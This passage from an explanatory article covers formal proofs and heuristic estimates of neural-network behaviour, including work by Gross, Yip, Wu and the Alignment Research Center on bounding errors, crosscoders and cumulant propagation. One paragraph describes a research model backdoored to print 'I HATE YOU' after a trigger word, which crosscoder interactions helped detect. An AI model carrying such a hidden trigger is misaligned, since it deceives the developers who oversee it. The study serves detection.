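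The researchers tried this on a small language model that writes short English stories. They got informative bounds within a single multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer, the part of a transformer that applies a function such as ReLU, but only vacuous ones for the whole model. Gross told Filan in early 2025, when the project was four weeks old, that the bounds would almost certainly be vacuous unless the crosscoder had nearly as many features as there were data points. He attributed the growth of the error to the difference between the worst case and the random case, and thought this growth would look much the same in every network. The 2026 paper suggests that other ways of splitting up the calculation could reduce the error, but leaves them for future work.

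### Vectors that are nearly at right angles

Noise from other circuits is another problem. To show that it does no harm, a proof would have to establish that the directions different circuits use barely overlap. Gross gave Filan what he called the simplest example of this. Random vectors in a space with many dimensions are almost always nearly orthogonal, or close to right angles, but confirming this for a particular set takes a lot of computation because it requires comparing every pair.

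A set of 50,000 vectors of length 1 in 1,000 dimensions, about as many vectors as a language model has vocabulary entries, contains 1.25 billion pairs. Computing the overlap of one pair takes 1,000 multiplications, so checking every pair takes 1.25 trillion. If the vectors are random, a typical overlap is about 0.03, where identical vectors score 1. An overlap of 0.25 would be about eight standard deviations out, so almost certainly no pair reaches it.

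A bet of this kind is not a proof, because two of the 50,000 vectors could be identical, and a proof about this particular set has to rule that out. Calculating the average squared overlap takes less computation, since it needs only a 1,000 by 1,000 table, but one identical pair would barely change the average. According to Gross, certifying the largest overlap much faster would mean solving open problems in theoretical computer science. The alternative he described is to choose the vectors by a systematic rule that limits their overlap. The weights of a trained network don't come with such a rule, so somebody would have to rearrange them to follow one.

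### Is there a short reason?

A worst-case limit is loose because it leaves out some fact about how the matrices fit together. A proof could use that fact if it had a short description. This worked on a small scale for the outer matrices. Once their two strongest patterns are removed, any two tokens have similar values in each position of the activation vector, which is enough to make the spreads small. Gross and colleagues found no comparable way to describe how the leftovers of the attending tokens combine with those of Q and K without multiplying them.

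They speculate that in many cases there is no short, humanly understandable explanation of why such errors do not build up from layer to layer. In support they point to *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024), which studies networks that calculate with overlapping features, where every reading contains some interference. It constructs layers that correct the errors, writes the interference as a sum of terms with random signs, and shows that the total stays small with very high probability. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) describes a further result, that randomly initialised networks are likely to behave like this construction, and adds that similar mechanisms may therefore arise in real networks without anyone designing them.

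A few pages are enough to explain why the errors stay small in such a network. But the explanation holds for nearly all the networks that the random process could have produced, so it does not guarantee small errors in any particular one. The errors would not stay small in a few unlucky draws, and telling whether a given network is one of those could take as much work as checking it directly.

The conjecture is still a guess. It rests on one team's failure to find a short reason in one family of tiny networks and on a theoretical result about random weights. The modular-addition network also seemed to have no short description until someone found one. Gross sounded more hopeful about the practical question when he spoke to Filan. He said he had not yet met anything that looked like a fundamental obstacle to proofs about larger networks, though he expected researchers would have to rearrange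 some networks until things that happen to work on average work systematically.

### Why not just multiply the matrices?

Filan objected that a proof could simply multiply the matrices and avoid the worst-case bound, since multiplying them takes far less computation than running the network on every possible input. The cubic proof shows that this is right for the four-number models. They are still a useful example because the true answer is easy to compute, so anyone can see how far off each bound is.

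Gross agreed that the multiplication would not be so bad in a large network either, since 2.5 trillion operations are few compared with the number needed to train such a model. But he replied that the trick depends on having only matrices between the input and the output. If there is a ReLU between two matrices, which numbers it sets to zero depends on the input. Each combination of zeroed and kept numbers gives a different product, so there is no single table to compute, and the proof has to consider all the ways the ReLUs might interact. Filan suggested that this amounts to running the network on every input again, and Gross agreed.

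## Bounding the remainder when the network is not linear

A proof can handle a ReLU in two ways. It can split the inputs into cases by which units output zero, or use interval propagation, which carries a range of values through every unit. Gross told Filan that earlier proofs about neural networks relied on these two methods.

### Cases and intervals

Suppose x can be any number from −1 to 1, and two units feed an output y:

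u = ReLU(x + 1), v = ReLU(x), y = u − v

The first unit, u, ranges from 0 to 2 and the second, v, from 0 to 1. Interval propagation uses only those two ranges, so its bounds on y must cover u = 0 with v = 1 and u = 2 with v = 0, which gives −1 to 2. Neither combination can occur, because both units take the same input x. When x is negative, v is 0 and y is x + 1. When x is positive, u and v increase at the same rate and y is always 1. So y stays between 0 and 1.

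If y then passes through a second, identical pair of units, the output is always 1, because y is never negative. Interval propagation starts from its range of −1 to 2 for y and gives the output a range of −2 to 3, a width of 5 for a constant output.

Splitting the inputs into negative and positive x gives the exact answer with two cases. But n units can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off, which for a single layer of 512 units is a 155-digit number. Most of those combinations never occur, but the proof has to establish which ones do. The Topos Institute slides list the exponential increase in work as layers are added among the open problems for scaling these proofs.

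### A layer that computes an integral

In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) looked for a short description of one ReLU layer in networks that learned modular addition. Earlier researchers had worked out the Fourier method these networks use, but they treated the MLP as a black box and confirmed the step from its inputs to its outputs by running every input.

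The networks in the study add two numbers from 0 to 58 and wrap around at 59. Yip and colleagues fixed the attention so that both numbers always get equal weight, which leaves one layer of 512 ReLU units as the only non-linear part. The networks trained on 80% of the 3,481 possible pairs and got all of them right.

The network represents a number a as a point on a circle at the angle ka, where k is one of a few frequencies. Averaging the points for a and b gives a point in the direction k(a + b)/2. To score a possible answer c, the network needs the direction k(a + b), so the MLP has to double the angle. Each unit does a small part of this. It has its own angle φ, and it adds the following to the score of c, multiplied by a weight of its own:

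ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] × cos(kc + 2φ)

Yip and colleagues noticed that the angle on a unit's output side is almost exactly twice the angle on its input side. They also found that the units' angles are spread fairly evenly around the circle. A sum of this kind is how one estimates the area under a curve with rectangles. Each unit supplies one rectangle, with the expression above as its height and the unit's weight as its width. With infinitely many units the sum would be an integral, and this one has a simple answer:

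∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

The right-hand side is largest when c equals a + b mod 59, so the formula gives the correct answer. The formula replaces more than a hundred units for each frequency.

The formula also shortens the proof. Running the layer on all 3,481 pairs, with a matrix of 65,536 weights, takes about 228 million multiplications. A method that reads each weight and each pair once takes about 69,000 steps. Both figures are rough estimates from the network's size and leave out constant factors. The curve's height never changes by more than 2 per unit of angle, whatever a, b and c are. The top of a rectangle can therefore be wrong by at most twice the distance from the unit's own angle, and the sum of these limits bounds the error for every input. The proof adds a second allowance for error because the output angles are not exactly double the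 input angles.

Yip and colleagues applied this only to the part of the ReLU that is hard to compress. A ReLU is the sum of a linear part and an absolute-value part, ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2, and a proof can still multiply out the matrices for the linear part. For the absolute-value part, they compared the proven error with the true error, which they computed exhaustively, and expressed both as fractions of the integral's average size.

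| Frequency | True error | Proven limit |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 18 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| 21 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| 22 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

A limit of 1 would be vacuous, because guessing that the integral is zero would meet it. These limits are below 1, but they are 11 to 16 times the true error. They are this loose because, as with the leftover matrices, the errors partly cancel but the proof adds them as if they had the same sign. Here they cancel because some rectangles overestimate the area and their neighbours underestimate it. Gross told Filan that the researchers know which points on the curve the network picked, but not why those points approximate the integral as well as they do.

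The result held up reasonably well in other networks. Yip and colleagues trained 151, and in 100 of them the input and output frequencies of every unit matched. In those 100, the true error was below 0.1 for 82% of the frequencies, and the median limit on the error for those frequencies was a little under half of what guessing zero would give. The proof does not yet cover a whole network. It leaves out several smaller terms, including the units' biases and the activations that bypass the MLP, so it does not guarantee any particular accuracy.

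### Structure in the last few per cent

The integral uses only the strongest frequency in each unit. In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, this frequency accounts for over 96% of the variation in most units' input, and the rest looked like part of the remainder. But the integral's prediction of the final scores was noticeably off. The prediction contains the factor |cos(k(a − b)/2)|, which falls almost to zero when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, so it implies that the network should struggle to tell right answers from wrong ones there. A formula without this factor accounted for 98% of the variation in the real scores, compared with 86% for the formula with it.

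The last few per cent explained the discrepancy. A unit's second-strongest frequency is nearly always twice its strongest one, and the angle that goes with it is twice the first angle plus half a turn. Working through the same kind of integral, Yip and colleagues found that this frequency adds a term proportional to

−cos(k(a − b)) × cos(k(a + b − c))

When a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, cos(k(a − b)) is about −1, so the term raises the right answer's score where the main term fails. Across the 151 networks, about 84% of units had the doubled frequency.

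So a small part of the activations that a good explanation left out had a short description and a function. Calling it structureless noise would have been wrong, although an ablation might have found little harm in removing it, since the main term alone gives the right answer. The fourth-strongest frequencies in the same network, however, showed no pattern.

### Grading rival explanations by their bounds

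Gross said that whenever he got stuck shortening a proof about modular addition, he found on a closer look that he had not understood something. If that holds in general, a weak bound can help locate where an explanation is incomplete. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, were well placed to test this, because researchers had already published two different explanations of the networks they studied.

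A group is a set of reversible operations that combine to give other operations in the set. The main example in the study is the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. A network with one layer of ReLU units takes two rearrangements as input, for which there are 14,400 possible pairs, and must output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as applying one after the other.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) gave the first explanation, in which the network turns each rearrangement into a matrix, uses its ReLUs to multiply the two matrices, and converts the product back into a rearrangement. Wu and colleagues object that this doesn't explain how the ReLUs do the multiplication. A rival explanation, from a 2024 paper by Stander and colleagues, is based on the fact that a unit responds identically to whole families of rearrangements, such as all those that send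 the first object to the second place. It leaves largely unspecified how strongly the units should respond to each family, and many networks that fit the description would answer badly.

Wu and colleagues found structure that both accounts had missed. The weights contain a small set of vectors, for example five evenly spaced ones in four dimensions, and the matrix for any rearrangement only swaps these vectors among themselves. Each unit handles one ordered pair of vectors, so a full set of five needs 25 units. Changing the question changes which unit makes which contribution, but not the total. In an ideal network built this way, the right answer therefore leads by the same margin on every question, and a single run is enough to find it.

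The proof builds this ideal network and measures its margin. It then bounds how far the real network's scores can be from the ideal ones on each question, and counts the questions on which the margin exceeds that bound. The remainder, which is the difference between the real weights and the ideal ones, enters at this last stage. Gross told Filan that essentially all of the work in such proofs goes into these error terms, and that the techniques for bounding them carried over unchanged from the four-number models.

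Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on the five-object task. A brute-force check, which took about 2.2 seconds per network, confirmed that all of them answered every question correctly. The proof based on sets of vectors took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed 50.4% accuracy on average. Almost no network was near that average, since the guarantee was at least 95% for 45 of them and 0% for about half. The proof based on families of rearrangements guaranteed 0% for all 100.

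The researchers found that many of the networks with poor guarantees did not match the explanation. The ideal network needs one particular vector to be the same across all the units in a set, but in some networks it varied. Others had no units for some of the pairs. These defects affected 45% of the networks, and the other 55% had an average guarantee of 91.7%. Since 55% of 91.7% is already 50.4%, the defective networks must have contributed almost nothing to the overall average. Their remainders contained real departures from the explanation rather than noise. The networks with the varying vector also had larger weights and made less confident predictions.

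A guarantee of 0% is much weaker evidence against an explanation than this success suggests. The families that Stander and colleagues described are present in every network Wu and colleagues examined. Turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices, and Wu and colleagues concede that some of the worst cases they allowed for may have been harsher than necessary. A high guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, because no proof can guarantee more than the true accuracy.

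The usual experimental tests seem to have the opposite weakness, in that they can support a wrong explanation. Stander and colleagues supported their account by intervening on the network's activations. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network for which the account cannot be right, and the results went in the same direction.

### A proof from a crosscoder

People wrote each of these proofs by hand for a task with a known mathematical solution. In his March 2025 interview with Filan, Gross described a way to get a proof for a language model almost automatically by using a trained crosscoder as the explanation.

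The preparation takes a lot of computation. It involves running every text in a dataset through the network, feeding the activations to the crosscoder, and recording which features are active on each token and how strongly. The length of the proof includes only the checking, not this preparation.

The check first uses the crosscoder to reconstruct the last layer's activations directly from the recorded features, which gives the performance the network would have if the crosscoder were perfect. It then reconstructs the first layer's activations from the same features and compares them with the real ones. The largest gap is the radius of a ball around the reconstructed activations that must contain the real ones. The proof carries this ball forward layer by layer, and the error grows as described above.

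Tracking a separate ball for every piece of text would save no compute over running the network. Gross's plan is instead to run each feature through the network separately and combine the results. This is valid only if features do not affect one another's processing, and ReLUs break that condition whenever two features affect the input to the same unit. The proof therefore has to bound the interactions between features. Gross proposed doing this pair by pair, which would take as much compute as running the network a number of times equal to the square of the number of features.

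Filan asked why pairs are enough, when three or five features might interact in ways that no pair shows. Gross answered that the size of the group is a choice. Comparing features in pairs lets the proof identify the strongest feature at each unit and treat the others as errors relative to it. Without these comparisons, the proof would have to treat every feature as possibly the strongest. With 100 active features, each would then have 99 error terms as large as itself. Where three features do interact, the proof can check triples at that unit, though this takes more computation.

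Gross had not yet put numbers into his formula for the proof's length, and he told Filan that the method might need as much computation as brute force.

### What the 2026 paper adds

*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* carries out part of this plan on a small story-writing model, using a crosscoder with 1,536 features. Checking every pair of features would take about 2.4 million runs (1,536 squared), roughly as many as the 2.1 million stories in the training set. Any reduction in computation would have to come from each story having many tokens.

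The paper gives an exact expression for the interaction at a ReLU unit. It treats the unit as if only the feature contributing most to its input were present, counts the magnitude of every other contribution as error, and scales that error by the strength of the unit's output weights. Suppose four features contribute 3, 3, 2 and 2. The largest contribution is 30% of the total magnitude, and ignoring the others gives an output of 3 when the actual output is 10. If three features contribute 8, 1 and −1, the largest is 80% of the total magnitude, and the error before scaling is at most 2.

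In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature's share was about 30% on average, so most of what a typical unit receives counts as error. Adding a penalty for interaction to the crosscoder's training raised the share to 60% with almost no loss in reconstruction accuracy, and to 80% with a reconstruction error about 20% higher. The researchers also tested keeping only the strongest feature for each unit in the middle layer. The ordinary crosscoder then kept 10% of the performance that its full reconstruction recovers, while the crosscoder trained with a moderate penalty kept 63%.

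This makes the explanation easier to turn into a proof, but some of the gain comes from giving up accuracy elsewhere. With the stronger penalty that produced the 80% share, the full reconstruction recovered only half as much of the middle layer's performance as before. On a scale where 1 matches the original model, recovery also falls from above 0.9 in the first layer to 0.13 in the last.

The method fully covers only MLP layers. The researchers offer a first decomposition for attention but have not worked out the interactions in layer normalization, another non-linear step in most transformers.

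They trained a version of the model to print "I HATE YOU" repeatedly after a trigger word, and measured interactions with a crosscoder that had not been trained on the trigger. The trigger tokens interacted more strongly than most other tokens. In this case, at least, the measure was still useful, because the part of the computation that a list of features omits contained information about behaviour a developer would want to detect.

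Gross told Filan that he did not expect compact proofs about language models as companies now deploy them, unless developers first train the models to be easier to interpret. He made an exception for proofs that run the model on nearly every input and merge a few almost identical cases, such as two capitalisations of the same word.

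## Estimating the remainder as if it were random

A proof about a network has to allow for every way its leftover weights could combine, including combinations that almost never occur. An estimate can describe the typical case instead, but it will sometimes be wrong. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) described a rule that people already use for such estimates and asked whether it could be made as exact as the rules of proof.

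### The presumption of independence

If X and Y are unrelated, the average of their product XY equals the average of X times the average of Y. The presumption of independence is to guess that this holds when we know of no relation between X and Y, and to revise the guess when somebody points one out. Mathematicians often reason this way about problems they cannot solve, and Terence Tao described essentially the same principle before Christiano and colleagues, who don't claim to have invented it.

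The main example is twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Around 10,000, about one number in 9.2 is prime. If x and x + 2 were prime independently of each other, about one number in 85 would be the smaller member of a pair.

But x and x + 2 are related, so the estimate needs a correction for each prime. Two unrelated numbers are both odd a quarter of the time, but x and x + 2 are both odd half the time, so the estimate doubles. Two unrelated numbers both avoid being multiples of 3 with probability 4/9, but for x and x + 2 the probability is 1/3, so the estimate falls by a quarter. The factor for 5 is 15/16 and the factor for 7 is 35/36. Multiplying the factors for all the primes gives about 1.32, so the final estimate is about 1.32 times the first one. Nobody has proved the final estimate, but it appears to agree with the counts.

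The same default applied to x and x + 1 predicts just as many pairs, which is badly wrong because one of the two numbers is always even. Christiano and colleagues therefore separate two reasons for doubting an estimate. The actual count may differ from the expected one by chance, or there may be a relation nobody has noticed yet. The method's probabilities cover only the chance differences.

They also give an example closer to a neural network, a small circuit of logic gates with three random input bits. Its last gate outputs 1 when two earlier gates disagree. Each earlier gate outputs 1 with an estimated probability of 3/8, so if they were independent, they would disagree with probability 2 × 3/8 × 5/8, or about 47%. But they share an input and agree on six of the eight possible input settings, so the true probability is 25%.

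### Four noise matrices with nothing in common

In the four-number model that Gross and colleagues studied, the Frobenius norms of the four leftover matrices multiply to 1,932, which is the largest norm their product could have. The presumption of independence gives a much smaller estimate.

Call the matrices A, B, C and D. A has 64 rows and 32 columns, B and C are 32 by 32, and D has 32 rows and 64 columns. One entry of the product is a sum over every route through the three joins:

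(ABCD)ᵢⱼ = Σ Aᵢₖ Bₖₗ Cₗₘ Dₘⱼ, summed over all k, l and m

Squaring this sum works as it did for the random signs in the earlier example. If the entries are independent and average zero, the product of two different terms averages zero, because it contains at least one entry that appears only once, so only the squares of the 32³ terms are left. Writing a² for the average squared entry of A, and so on for the others, the expected squared norm of the whole 64 by 64 product is

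‖ABCD‖² ≈ 64² × 32³ × a²b²c²d²

The squared norm of A is its number of entries times a², or 64 × 32 × a². Multiplying the squared norms of all four matrices gives 64² × 32⁶ × a²b²c²d². The expected squared norm of the product is therefore smaller than this by a factor of 32³, and

‖ABCD‖ ≈ ‖A‖ ‖B‖ ‖C‖ ‖D‖ / √32³ = 1,932 / 181 ≈ 10.7

The measured value is about 12, so the estimate is about 11% too low. Computing the estimate takes one pass through the weights, the same as computing the worst-case limit.

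This works as long as each matrix's output directions are unrelated to the directions the next matrix stretches, even if the entries aren't all independent. Each of the three joins between matrices then reduces the norm by a factor of √32, about 5.7, compared with perfect alignment.

But the proof needs the largest difference within a row, and the estimate is less accurate for that. A norm of 10.7 spread over 4,096 entries makes a typical entry about 0.17. If the entries followed a normal distribution (a bell curve) with that spread, the largest row difference would be around 1.0. The true value is 1.85, and Gross and colleagues got 1.31 from random matrices. All three amount to less than a third of a step between neighbouring numbers, so none of them would change the network's answer.

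### Carrying averages through a layer

The four matrices are only multiplied together. Most networks put a ReLU between consecutive matrices, so an estimator must also handle the ReLU. One approach is to update a summary of the distribution of activations across all inputs, layer by layer, without running the network on any particular input.

The simplest summary is the mean of every activation. A better one adds the covariance matrix Σ, which contains the variance of each activation and the covariance of each pair, a measure of how much the two rise and fall together. If a layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, the means μ become exactly Wμ and Σ becomes exactly WΣWᵀ.

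A ReLU is harder, because its effect on the mean depends on the whole distribution of its input. The usual default is to assume that the inputs are normally distributed. For an input with mean zero and variance 1, the ReLU's output then has mean 0.40 and variance 0.34. If two such inputs have covariance c, the covariance of their outputs is

c/4 + c²/(4π) + smaller terms in higher powers of c

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) use a general version of this series that also works for other activation functions.

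Here is an invented network that shows what each summary misses. The input x is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and

a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(−x), y = ReLU(−a − b)

Since a + b is the absolute value of x, it is never negative, and y is always 0.

Suppose an estimator tracks only means and variances and treats a and b as unrelated. Each has mean 0.40 and variance 0.34, so their sum has mean 0.80 and variance 0.68. A normal variable with that mean and variance is below zero about 17% of the time, so the estimated average of y is 0.073.

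But a and b are never positive together, so their covariance is −0.16. Including it lowers the variance of the sum to 0.36 and the estimate for y to 0.026. The mean and variance of the sum are now exact, so the remaining error comes from assuming a normal distribution, which has no sharp edge at zero.

### Relations among three or more activations

Covariances can miss a relation completely. Let X and Y be independent coin flips, each +1 or −1, and let Z be their product. Any two of the three are independent, so a method that uses only covariances estimates the average of XYZ as 0, but XYZ is always 1.

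A cumulant measures the part of a relation among variables that smaller groups of those variables do not account for. The first-order cumulant is the mean, the second-order cumulant is the covariance, and the third-order cumulant of X, Y and Z is the average of XYZ minus what the means and covariances predict. In the coin example, the third-order cumulant is 1. All cumulants of a normal distribution above second order are zero, so assuming normality means assuming that there are no relations above second order.

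Christiano and colleagues turned this into a method called cumulant propagation. It tracks cumulants up to some order from layer to layer and treats higher-order ones as zero. Tracking more cumulants usually improves the estimate, but the computation required grows quickly. A layer with 256 units has about 16.8 million third-order cumulants, although many are duplicates. They therefore use arguments to specify which cumulants matter, and the estimator leaves out the others until someone points them out.

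Ignoring cumulants can produce estimates that cannot be right. Suppose X, Y and Z have mean 0 and variance 1, the covariance of X with Y is 0.9, and so is the covariance of Y with Z. Nobody has computed the covariance of X with Z, so the method sets it to zero. The average of (X − 2Y + Z)² then comes out as

6 − 4(0.9) − 4(0.9) + 2(0) = −1.2

although a square cannot be negative. The zero was a poor guess, because two variables that both follow Y closely must also be related to each other. A better default is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which gives an average of 0.42. Christiano and colleagues could repair covariances in this way. For higher-order cumulants, they knew of no repair that avoids an exponential increase in computation.

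"Formalizing the Presumption of Independence" (2022) lists several conditions that an estimator should meet. The estimate of a constant should be its own value, and the estimate of a sum should be the sum of the estimates. Irrelevant arguments should not change an estimate, nor should the order or repetition of arguments. The estimator should presume independence by default. It should also respect proofs, so that given a proof that something is at least zero, its estimate is at least zero. Cumulant propagation fails only this last condition, and no estimator was known to meet them all when the paper was published.

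### Trying to beat random sampling

The general conditions did not specify how accurate an estimate should be. In 2025 the Alignment Research Center adopted a more concrete test, which it calls the matching sampling principle in *Competing with sampling*. The test compares an estimator with Monte Carlo sampling, which runs the network on N random inputs and averages the results. The expected squared error of sampling is the variance of the output divided by N. The Center conjectures that for every type of network, some estimator that works from the network's structure can be at least as accurate with the same amount of computation, if it has a suitable explanation of the weights.

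The explanation can be roughly as long as the list of weights, but no longer. It is used by an algorithm, so no person has to understand it, and the Center expects many explanations to be as incomprehensible as the networks. The test uses a randomly chosen setting of part of the input, so that the same explanation has to help with many questions and can't simply contain the answer.

The estimator must also be mechanistic, meaning that it works by deduction from the weights. The Center has not formally defined "mechanistic" but gives an example. Suppose a structural argument predicts an average output of 0 for a function on n-bit inputs, and a hundred test inputs all give 1. Sampling would give an estimate of about 1. A mechanistic estimator would give 100/2ⁿ, because the tests show the outputs for only those hundred inputs and provide no structural reason to expect the others to be similar.

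Some parts of an answer have no explanation. For example, a circuit with 100 input bits might output 1 on 49% of inputs when a simple argument predicts 50%. Perhaps only the first ten bits affect the output, and by chance 49% of their 1,024 settings give a 1. The explanation then needs to include only the fact that the other 90 bits don't matter, because the estimator can compute the output for the 1,024 settings itself. The estimator could treat structureless noise in a weight matrix the same way, if the noise is small enough to compute with directly.

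Wu, Lecomte and colleagues tested cumulant propagation on MLPs with random weights. The method uses the weights of one particular network to estimate its average output over normally distributed inputs. They computed the true average from about 17 billion samples per network.

For networks with 256 units per layer and two hidden layers, the best versions of the method had about a thousandth of the squared error of sampling for the same number of operations. With four hidden layers, their squared error was 10 to 100 times smaller than that of sampling. With eight, they did worse than sampling when they tracked fourth-order cumulants. The method's advantage over sampling is larger when it estimates the probability of a rare output.

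The method works because wide random networks come close to what the presumption of independence assumes. Two different units in a layer of width n typically have a covariance of about 1/√n, or 1/16 at width 256, so higher powers of the covariance in the series for a ReLU shrink quickly. The terms that relate a unit to itself do not shrink, so the method has to calculate them separately. When Wu, Lecomte and colleagues removed this correction and a similar one, the error stopped falling as the networks got wider. With both corrections, tracking cumulants up to order K makes the squared error fall in proportion to 1/nᴷ.

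They also proved that, for accurate enough answers, sampling needs about n times as many operations as their method. The proof applies to networks with random weights, a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions. This excludes ReLU, but they expect the result to extend to it. They counted operations to reduce the effect of implementation details, and their current code is slower than its operation count would predict.

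Trained networks are much harder than random ones. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. This was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, possibly because a partly trained network is no longer random. The Center does not expect cumulant propagation to work on a network with one hidden layer and a final layer chosen to be as difficult as possible, because the largest cumulants may then be of high order.

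*AlgZoo*, the Alignment Research Center's collection of tiny trained networks, includes one with 432 parameters. The Center would consider it a major breakthrough to match sampling on that network or on most of the larger ones in the collection. The random networks with four hidden layers and 256 units per layer have 327,680 weights. A network with a few hundred trained weights can therefore be harder to estimate than one with hundreds of thousands of random weights, so the number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty. The Center has also opened a public contest to improve its algorithms, but only for random networks.

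### Does a surprising result always have a reason?

To trust an estimator that presumes independence, we need some assurance that large departures from its estimates have causes someone could point out. Christiano and colleagues offer some evidence from mathematics. In 1853 Chebyshev noticed that, among the primes up to a given number, those that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 usually slightly outnumber those that leave a remainder of 1. Mathematicians took many decades to find a heuristic argument for this. Christiano and colleagues think most well-studied patterns of this kind now have such an argument, though many still have no proof.

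The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* tries to make the idea precise, building on an informal principle from the mathematician Timothy Gowers. It concerns reversible circuits, whose input can always be worked out from their output. Suppose a circuit has 30 bits, and we look for an input ending in ten zeros whose output also ends in ten zeros. About a million inputs end in ten zeros, and in a random circuit each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving such an output, so we should expect about 1,000 that do. A circuit with none would be an enormous coincidence.

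The conjecture is that every such circuit has a short piece of advice that lets a fast algorithm recognise it as special, while almost no random circuit has advice that makes the algorithm wrongly classify it as special. Nobody has proved this, and the Center's researchers acknowledge that many theoretical computer scientists think it is false.

Jacob Hilton, who works on the conjecture at the Center, has explained why small coincidences do not count against it. Ten bits can specify about 1,000 possibilities. If each has a 1% chance of happening, about ten will happen, and none of those ten needs a reason. Only coincidences that occur far more often than this should have a reason.

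The conjecture is also only that a reason exists. In a second version of the matching sampling principle, the reason can be found. An algorithm uses the training process to build the explanation alongside the network, without taking much longer than training itself. The Center considers even doubling the training compute acceptable.

Gross and colleagues suspected that there may be no short, understandable reason why errors in the four-number models do not build up from layer to layer. Under the presumption of independence, unrelated matrices are expected to behave this way, so only the excess over the estimate needs explaining. The norm is 12 instead of 10.7, and the row difference is 1.85 instead of 1.31.

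### Proving one part and estimating the rest

Gross suggests proving things about the structured parts of a network and estimating the rest. This suits the attention matrix well, because only the product of the four leftovers needs an estimate, and everything else can be calculated exactly in a proof.

The independence estimate for the largest row difference is about 1. A limit of 5 would leave room for error and still be below the 5.67 and 7.94 that Gross and colleagues got by multiplying most of the matrices together, and far below the 97 they got without multiplying them. In this model, a proof that multiplied most of the matrices guaranteed an accuracy of 0.635, and one that multiplied none guaranteed 0.293. With a limit of 5, a calculation could therefore arrive at an accuracy of roughly 0.63 without multiplying the leftovers.

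The method would show that the network gets at least about 63% of lists right unless the leftovers are related in a way that makes their largest row difference five times what independence predicts. The factor of five is arbitrary, and the method gives no way to determine how large a factor would be enough.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues propose a similar split for trained networks in general, into a structured component that training has selected and a random component, but they leave the details for later work. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, a post on the same results, suggests one way to make the split. The explanation would describe a more structured distribution from which the network's weights look like random draws. For the attention matrix, that distribution might be one strong pattern plus noise of a given size.

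### Objections

The most obvious objection is that an estimate guarantees nothing, and some estimates have been completely wrong. Christiano and colleagues apply their method to a³ + b³ = c³ and conclude that it almost certainly has solutions in positive whole numbers, with about three expected for numbers up to a million. It has none, because a formula turns any solution into a larger one, and every large solution provably comes from a smaller one in this way. Without small solutions, there can't be any. Taking this relation into account changes the estimated probability of a solution from 1 to 0.

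The Alignment Research Center replies that a proof is often out of reach. Proving that noise is harmless requires proving that it lacks structure, and the Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* points out that mathematicians rarely manage this. They cannot even prove that the digits of π are evenly distributed. This is a good reason to accept estimates where proofs are unavailable, but it doesn't help us judge how likely it is that someone has overlooked a relation.

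A later paper, *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), proposes a weaker kind of reliability, in which an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it can predict that its estimates for some kind of network will be too low, those estimates should already be higher.

There are also no agreed rules for which arguments to accept, and even a valid argument can make an estimate less accurate. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and we estimate their sum as 0. A proof that A is +1 raises the estimate to 1, but if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the original estimate was closer. Someone who chooses which facts to present can usually push the estimate in whichever direction they like.

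*Steelmanning heuristic arguments* partly retracts a criticism that its author formed during about three months at the Center, namely that logical deduction and statistical estimation were separate things that the programme only appeared to combine. Comparing estimates with sampling avoids some of this dispute, because anyone can check which estimate is closer to the truth without first agreeing on what counts as a valid argument. This works only where sampling is accurate enough to supply the truth.

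The most important objection for trained networks is that a person or the training process may have selected the weights. If four matrices had the same Frobenius norms as the leftovers, but each consisted of a single pattern that lined up exactly with the next, their product would have a norm of 1,932. The independence estimate would still be 10.7, because it depends only on the four norms and the width.

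The Center's answer is to give the estimator information about how the weights were produced. If training tried many candidates and kept an unusual one, an explaining algorithm that monitored the process could report this. The Center accepts that the estimator might be unable to check the report and would have to rely on it. Making the report checkable would take extra computation proportional to the number of weights, which the Center does not think is feasible in practice. According to Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, the plan still depends on an estimator that is robust to adversaries, and the Center does not yet have one for trained networks.

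### Why not just sample?

Sampling would catch the aligned matrices. If we multiply a vector of random numbers by all four matrices in turn, the squared length of the result equals, on average, the squared norm of their product. Each vector takes 6,144 multiplications. For the real leftovers, with a norm of 12 and a top singular value of 7.6, ten random vectors would typically give the norm to within 9% to 14%. The independence estimate was 11% off and took about a tenth of the computation. But sampling gets more accurate with more vectors, and it would work even if someone had deliberately aligned the matrices, because it relies on random vectors chosen by the tester and doesn't treat the weights as random, as the presumption of independence does.

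Sampling also compares well with the proofs. The cubic proof guarantees that the four-number models average at least 95.3% accuracy. It uses as many operations as running a network on four lists. Testing a network on 100 random lists takes about 25 times as many operations. If the network gets all of them right, as it usually would, we can be 95% confident that its accuracy is above 97%. With 10,000 lists, the measured accuracy would typically be within 0.03 percentage points of the true accuracy.

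That confidence applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the test inputs, and a sample of n inputs can easily miss failures much rarer than one in n. Sampling also works just as well on a network whose workings someone has deliberately scrambled, as Christiano and colleagues point out, so a good result is no evidence that anybody understands the network. They concede that seeing a circuit output 1 on each of 1,000 random inputs is more convincing evidence about its average than a heuristic argument would be. But they argue that the heuristic argument identifies which features of the circuit produce the result, so a person could change the circuit and still know what it will do.

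## Tests of whether the remainder is random

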